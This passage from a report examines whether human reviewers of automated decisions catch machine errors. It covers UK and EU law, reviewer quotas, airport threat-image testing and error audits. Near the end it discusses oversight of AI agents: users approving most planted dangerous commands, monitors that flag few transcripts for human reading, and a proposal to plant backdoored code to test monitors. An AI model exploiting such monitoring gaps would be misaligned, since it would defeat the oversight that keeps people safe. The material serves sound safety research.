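Worker Info Exchange warned in 2023 that a UK bill would take away the protection that British drivers had just used in Amsterdam. That bill lapsed, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made a similar change. Companies in the UK may now make most significant decisions entirely by software, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. They must tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request.

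The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A decision that a person merely rubber-stamps is usually lawful in Britain, provided the company admits it was automated and offers the required safeguards. A company that wrongly counts the rubber stamp as meaningful involvement may deny people the review they are entitled to.

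The Act doesn't mention time, but the UK regulator's guidance treats reviewers' caseloads as relevant to whether their involvement is meaningful. An employer who gives reviewers the power to override decisions but no time to use it would have trouble defending this to the regulator. However, the guidance contains no figure comparable to the US limit of 100 cervical slides a day, and it does not bind the courts. Ministers could settle the matter for particular kinds of decision, since the Act lets them specify by regulation what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

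### What the AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both the design and the use of the software. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, managing workers, credit scoring, and health and life insurance. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias.

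Making reviewers aware that software makes mistakes is a modest goal, since experienced radiologists know this and still missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them. The duty falls on the company that builds the system, but the employer who buys it usually sets the pace of review. A provider could supply a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a large override button, and the employer could still allow only eight seconds per case.

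Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". A court could reasonably read support as including enough time, since training is of little use to a reviewer who has no time to open the file. But the article does not mention time, quotas or staffing levels, so it is unclear whether an organisation that gives reviewers only seconds per item complies.

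The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification is meant to keep the second reviewer from copying the first, although both could still defer to the software.

Most of these duties do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

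| AI Act rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit, including Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

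The Act may eventually affect quotas in another way. It classes AI as high-risk if it monitors and evaluates workers' performance, or allocates tasks according to their behaviour. Software that ranks content moderators by speed could therefore be high-risk even if the classifier whose decisions they check is not. A manager would then have to oversee the system that sets the moderators' pace. A simple countdown timer would probably not be covered, because it isn't AI.

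### The Platform Work Directive

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive covers companies such as Uber that organise people's work through an app. It is more specific than the GDPR and requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent would not make an automatic suspension lawful.

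On a literal reading of the directive, somebody who confirms a suspension in two seconds has taken the decision. A US judge rejected much the same argument in the Cigna case, where a doctor had only to push a button, but the judge was interpreting the terms of an insurance plan. The directive's other provisions make the literal reading less attractive. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems effectively, and those staff need the competence, training and authority to override the systems' decisions. The staffing requirement is closer to a rule about pace than anything in the GDPR or Article 14, because a platform can only give each case more time by hiring more people or flagging fewer drivers. National authorities and courts must still decide how many staff are enough.

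The directive also protects overseers from dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment for doing that job. This addresses pressure on reviewers that extra time cannot remove, such as naviHealth's length-of-stay targets. A platform that marked down its reviewers for overriding the software would risk breaking the law. The GDPR has no equivalent protection.

Workers can demand an explanation for decisions that an automated system made or supported, and the platform must give written reasons if it suspends or closes an account. Under this rule, the fourth driver in Amsterdam would have had a right to an explanation despite the interview. The AI Act contains a broader but weaker right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, including decisions that a person made.

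### Do oversight duties make things worse?

Ben Green thinks many of these rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that banned solely automated decisions, insisted on human discretion or required meaningful human input. He argues that people generally cannot do what such policies expect of them, so the policies give officials and the public a false sense of security, make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms, and shift the blame for failures onto frontline staff. Green would require a government agency to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and would then let the public review and reject the proposal.

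The experiments support the first step of this argument fairly well, at least for people in a hurry, but there is less evidence for the second. Reviewers' poor performance does not show that agencies would have abandoned their algorithms if the law had not let them rely on reviewers. Michigan's unemployment agency let its fraud software accuse people without any review, and nearly all of those accusations were wrong. If the alternative to poor review is no review, a duty to review may still help. Comparing agencies with and without such a duty would test Green's claim more directly, by showing which go on to adopt inaccurate systems.

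Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that adding a person to a machine does not necessarily combine the strengths of both, and can create weaknesses that neither has alone. For example, a reviewer may become less attentive as the software improves. They argue that the law should regulate the human and the machine as one system, starting with what the person is there to do. For Uber, that would mean looking at how many drivers the software flagged, how many staff checked the flags and what information they had, instead of asking whether an employee had the authority to overrule the software. This approach addresses quotas most directly, because the pace of review is part of the system being regulated. It also demands more from regulators, who would need different standards for a fraud team, a hospital and a bank.

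Defenders of individual rights value the reviewer for another reason. Someone wrongly accused of fraud needs a person who can listen, explain the decision and reverse it. Kaminski herself argued for a right to contest automated decisions in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), written with Jennifer Urban, so the two positions are compatible. Contesting a decision can bring in facts that were never in the file, which even a perfect check of the software's reasoning cannot do. Metikoš points out that people need to know the grounds for a decision before they can challenge it.

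The drawback is that few people use such rights. Cigna expected patients to appeal 5% of PxDx denials. At that rate, 60,000 denials would lead to 3,000 appeals, and a doctor could spend 20 minutes on each in 1,000 hours. Reviewing all 60,000 claims in the same time would leave one minute for each, which probably isn't enough for a real review. But if doctors reviewed only the appeals, nobody would check the other 57,000 denials.

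## What the cases share, where they differ and which remedies have evidence

Crootof, Kaminski and Price propose regulating the reviewer and the software as one system, which requires knowing the same few facts about every workplace. The table gives these facts for the best-documented jobs, with the most gaps in the last column.

| Reviewer | Who sets the pace | Time per item | What the employer scores | What disagreeing costs | Do errors come back to the reviewer? | Measured catch rate |
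|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical screening technologist | The laboratory, below a legal maximum | 3.7 to 5 minutes in one experiment | Speed, and a recheck of 10% of negative slides | A search of the whole slide | Some, through rechecks | Only for abnormal slides overall, not for cells the imager left out |
| Radiologist | Employers, pay per scan and the queue | Median of 16 to 30 seconds for a mammogram in Germany | Sometimes turnaround time | Time, and blame if the AI was right | Some, through later scans and diagnoses | 39% of 14 cancers the AI missed, in a test |
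| Content moderator | The platform and its contractor | About 19 seconds in India | Speed, and agreement with an auditor or software | A lower score and perhaps a lower bonus | Mostly as audit results | None published |
| Amazon video reviewer | A timer and a ranking | 6 to 13 seconds in one ranking | Speed, and accuracy by an undisclosed standard | Unknown | Unknown | None published |
| Amazon shift manager | Daily output goals | No set time | The department's output | Time, and perhaps output | If the worker contests the warning | None published |
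| Cigna doctor | Batches of 50 denials | 1.2 seconds on average | Number of cases cleared | Time spent outside the batch | Rarely, because few patients appeal | None published |
| naviHealth case manager | The caseload | About an hour per patient in a busy week | Closeness to the forecast | A missed target and possible dismissal | Through appeals | None published |
| Chatbot rater | The contractor's timer | 3 to 15 minutes | Speed, and sometimes agreement | Time, sometimes unpaid | No sign that they do | None published |
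| User of a coding agent | The agent's requests | The user decides | Nothing | A delay to the user's own work | Often, when something breaks | 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, among paid testers |

### Pressure from the clock, the score and the queue

More time per item would help only reviewers who have the relevant information and no incentive to ignore it. If each of these employers doubled the time, a moderator could read a whole post instead of only the highlighted slur. The change would do little for a Cigna doctor who doesn't have the patient's file or a naviHealth case manager who has a length-of-stay target to meet.

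The order of the queue can do harm even when nobody feels hurried. When triage software misses a patient's clot, that patient's scan waits behind the flagged ones. More time per scan or a fairer score would not help that patient. The hospital would have to limit how long any scan can wait, or move some unflagged scans forward at random.

The consequences of disagreeing with the machine also differ in kind. A technologist who distrusts the imager's fields has to search the whole slide, which takes about 4.8 minutes. If technologists found a lesion in one of every ten such searches, each lesion would take 48 minutes to find, and a laboratory could hire enough staff to cover that. At naviHealth, disagreeing led to a worse score against the forecast, which hiring more staff would not have changed.

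Some reviewers override the machine anyway. Radiologists rejected 30% of clot alerts in their first year with the software, and Amazon's managers often overrode staffing recommendations. Both groups had their own information to check the machine's answer against, and neither lost points for disagreeing. But the managers also had departments to protect, so some of their overrides probably hurt the warehouse as a whole. Professional standing doesn't guarantee careful review either. The technologists in Indianapolis were experienced, but they became less suspicious as soon as they had a target for speed.

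### When reviewers agree because the machine is right

In most of these cases, the published evidence doesn't show whether override rates are low because the machine is usually right, as employers can argue, or because reviewers defer to it. Amazon has not published how many warnings its managers cancel. The radiologists' rejection rate fell from 30% to 12%, which could reflect learning or deference. Reversal rates for posts and insurance denials cover only the decisions that people appealed.

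Coding agents and breast screening offer better evidence, because researchers knew which outputs were wrong. Both cases show that people can be poor at detecting an accurate machine's errors. Most of the requests that Claude Code's users approve are probably safe, but Anthropic's testers also approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so people like them would keep approving nearly everything if the agent became less safe. In breast screening, AI increased the number of cancers found in routine screening, yet experienced readers caught far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed.

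If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna's doctors had nothing to check a denial against, so their signatures added no safeguard, even if most of the denials were correct. This conclusion doesn't depend on what share of wrong denials the doctors caught.

The machine's accuracy is a reason to trust the machine, but it doesn't show that the review works. An employer who wants to defend the review has to show that reviewers would notice if the machine went wrong, and a small test is enough for a rough estimate. If the employer plants 20 errors, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors will find about 18, and one who catches 10% will find about 2. Large samples are needed only to detect smaller differences.

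### False bombs in real bags

Some evidence supports workload limits, forced delays and having reviewers read each item before the AI's answer appears, but an employer who adopts one of these still needs to check whether reviewers catch more errors. One way is to plant test items, as airports have done for decades.

Threat Image Projection software adds a stored image of a threat to 1% to 4% of the bags screeners examine. When a screener sees something suspicious, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether it planted a threat. If it did, the screener looks at the bag again without the planted image, since the bag may also contain a real threat. If it didn't, staff inspect the bag. The system records each planted threat as a hit or a miss.

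The hit rate corresponds to H, the catch rate. The usual version of the system cannot measure F, the false alarm rate, because a screener who rejects a bag may have seen a forbidden water bottle rather than mistaken a harmless object for a bomb. Screeners could therefore improve their scores by rejecting more bags. Some systems avoid this problem by showing complete images of prepared bags, with and without threats.

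How many planted threats does it take to judge one person? Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of them, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They split each screener's results in half at random and checked how well the halves agreed. This gives the reliability of the score, meaning the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance and not luck. It rises with the number of test items according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

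new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new one is. On average, 125 planted threats gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. It took 214 to reach 0.8, the recommended minimum for decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, and 481 to reach 0.9. The number needed for each level grew over the four years as hit rates rose and screeners' scores became harder to tell apart. Hit rates may have risen because screeners became more skilled or because they learned to recognise the stored images. In the final six months, 82% of screeners had seen too few planted threats for a reliability of 0.8.

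If the same figures applied to other jobs, an employer who planted errors in 3% of items would need each reviewer to check about 7,100 items to reach 214 planted errors. That would take five shifts for a moderator who reviews 1,500 posts a day and 81 for a technologist who reviews 88 slides a day. Fast work is therefore easier to test, so employers have little excuse for not testing it.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners found 79% of these items over 1,184 tests. Screeners whose hit rate on planted threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found a larger share of the planted threats than of the real items, so the hit rate on planted threats is better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many real threats they will miss.

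Planted threats can also show when the pace becomes too fast. EU rules let screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, let 22 screeners continue for up to an hour. Their hit rate held steady when the workload was low or average. When it was high, they sped up as the session went on and found fewer threats. (The article prints the key coefficient with a sign that would mean the opposite, but this seems to be a misprint, since its abstract and discussion of the results both describe a fall.)

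An earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez, which the article cites, found a similar pattern. Among screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute, or one every 11 seconds, the hit rate fell from 94% to 87% within half an hour, so the share of missed threats more than doubled. Busy periods were not randomly assigned and may have differed in other ways. But these studies measured how professionals' performance at work varied with pace, and none of the platforms, insurers or warehouses discussed here has published anything similar.

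### What planted errors can teach reviewers to miss

An employer can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, and practice on those may not help with others. Becker and colleagues had people search for two rare targets, the letters T and O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, participants found more real examples of that letter but no more of the other. In a further experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen more often in the planted trials. Moderators tested only with obvious slurs might become better at finding slurs but no better at recognising coded threats.

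More hits can also come with more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared two ways of using the same working time. In one, two volunteers searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one volunteer searched each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With simulated tumours, the planted targets increased both hits and false alarms, while d′ stayed about the same. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in a clinic. Their result is a good reason not to replace a second reader with planted cases, but it matters less when planted cases are used to measure reviewers' performance, because that takes far fewer of them.

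Reviewers may also notice that an item is fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images with planted threats. By these ratings, 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a bomb that passed through the heel of a shoe or a gun on top of a small purse. But the effect on scores seems small. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) estimates that the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% if no threats had lain at odd angles.

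The choice of who runs the tests can distort the results more than an unrealistic test item does. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office, found that nearly 14% of US airports had submitted no results for planted threats in 2013. Officials blamed gaps in the data partly on new X-ray machines that were not compatible with the software. In 2015 an outside contractor repeated covert tests that local staff had been running at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had in the local tests. Local officials had struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise. The gap between the two sets of results narrowed after headquarters began discussing the contractor's results with local officials. An employer that publishes its own reviewers' catch rate could also make the test too easy, so an outsider should choose at least some of the items.

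Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies plant flaws in their agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the staff. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested some of the monitors this way. No company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Reviewers who suspect a test may take more care than usual, so the measured catch rate would probably be too high.

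### Auditing finished decisions at random

A random sample of finished decisions contains whatever errors occur in practice, including kinds that nobody thought to plant. A second expert judges each one blind, with as much time as it needs. For 95% confidence, the required number of items is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

where p is the expected error rate and m is the acceptable margin of error. To estimate an error rate of 5% to within 1 percentage point, n is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,825. A margin of 2 points requires only a quarter as many.

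The total number of decisions hardly affects this figure, so large organisations can audit their work by checking a small share of it. At ten minutes per item, 1,825 items take 304 hours.

An auditor can measure the error rate of final decisions by comparing them with the correct answers. To measure the catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that reviewers catch, the auditor must also compare the correct answers with the machine's original output. If the machine is wrong on 5% of items, a sample of 1,825 contains only about 91 of its errors, and a catch rate of 60% measured on 91 errors has a margin of about 10 points either way. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes about 369 errors, which means auditing nearly 7,400 items or planting 369 errors. Planting errors therefore takes less work when the aim is to measure the catch rate, though audits are better for finding out how many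 final decisions are wrong. An employer that uses both can plant the errors its audits uncover, so that reviewers don't practise only on errors a manager imagined.

Random audits are poor at finding rare errors. In the Swedish breast screening trial, 1.76 of every 1,000 women screened without AI later had an interval cancer, so a random sample of 1,825 of these women would include about three cases.

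Auditors also make mistakes, which is a more serious problem because a bigger sample doesn't correct for it. Suppose they miss 10% of wrong decisions and mark 2% of right ones as wrong. They would then report a true error rate of 5% as 6.4%, outside the one-point margin, and auditing ten times as many items would only make the wrong figure more precise. Having two experts judge each item separately, with a third to settle disagreements, should reduce the problem but at least doubles the cost. In content moderation, experts may never agree on some posts, and for those an audit can measure only how consistently people apply the rules.

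### Sending people fewer items

An employer that cannot afford more reviewers can give its current reviewers fewer items. Suppose a reviewer has five hours for 1,000 items, or 18 seconds each, and 50 of the items are wrong. On the curve from the worked example, with 15 seconds for opening and reading each item, the reviewer would catch about 6 errors. If the software instead sends only the 200 items it is least sure about, and 40 of those are wrong, the reviewer has 90 seconds for each and would catch about 35 errors. The low-prevalence effect should also be weaker, because a fifth of the items reviewed are now wrong instead of a twentieth.

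This works only if the software's confidence is lower on the items it gets wrong, and overall accuracy doesn't measure that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

The ten errors outside the selection in the example take effect without anyone seeing them, and a stricter filter can leave out far more. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's figures that the company's agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 of these, and people read about 50. If the monitors miss the same problems as the agents, people could read those 50 carefully and never learn of those problems.

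Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would help, but only with common problems. If people read 1,825 of them and found nothing wrong, the true rate of harmful transcripts could still be as high as 0.16%, or about 82,000 in 50 million. Planting flaws is a better way to test whether the whole process can detect harmful transcripts that rare.

A small review team also has little capacity in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years, although the team could presumably work faster in a crisis. Even prompt review may not stop an agent quickly. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor sent an alert within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A company that cuts the number of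 items people review should therefore also measure how long it takes to act on the rest.

### Dropping the human step openly

Dropping a review step that catches nothing makes the decisions no worse, and the company can no longer present the step as a safeguard. Candidates for removal include the signatures on Cigna's PxDx denials and the practice of asking users to approve every command when an automated check is already running. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' refusals would have stopped only 6 dangerous commands out of 1,053 that the automated check had let through.

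People affected by a decision may even gain from this honesty, since the right to human intervention in Britain and the right to an explanation in the Amsterdam case both depend on the decision counting as automated. But some laws rule this option out, including California's for refusals of care and the EU's Platform Work Directive for suspensions. Employers covered by such rules have to make human review effective.

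Companies may drop reviews that fail only because of how they are run. Doctors who catch nothing in 1.2 seconds without a file might catch a good deal if they had the file and five minutes to read it. A company could also give its reviewers too little time and then cite their results as proof that human review adds nothing. Dropping review could let more errors through. Michigan's fraud accusations were wrong far more often when nobody had reviewed them, although the two sets of cases may have differed. Before removing a review step, an employer should plant errors and measure how many reviewers catch when they have the complete file and enough time. If they do well under those conditions, the pace or the missing information caused the earlier failures.

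More often, a review step will catch few errors and take many hours. The German radiologists spent about 84 hours reading scans that the AI had tagged as normal for each cancer they found. Dropping that step would miss some cancers but free radiologists for work that might find more. An employer can't decide from a catch rate whether that trade is acceptable, but it can at least measure how many more errors would get through. It could drop the step for a random half of cases, audit both halves and restore the step if errors rose. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6%, it would need to audit roughly 8,000 items in each half.
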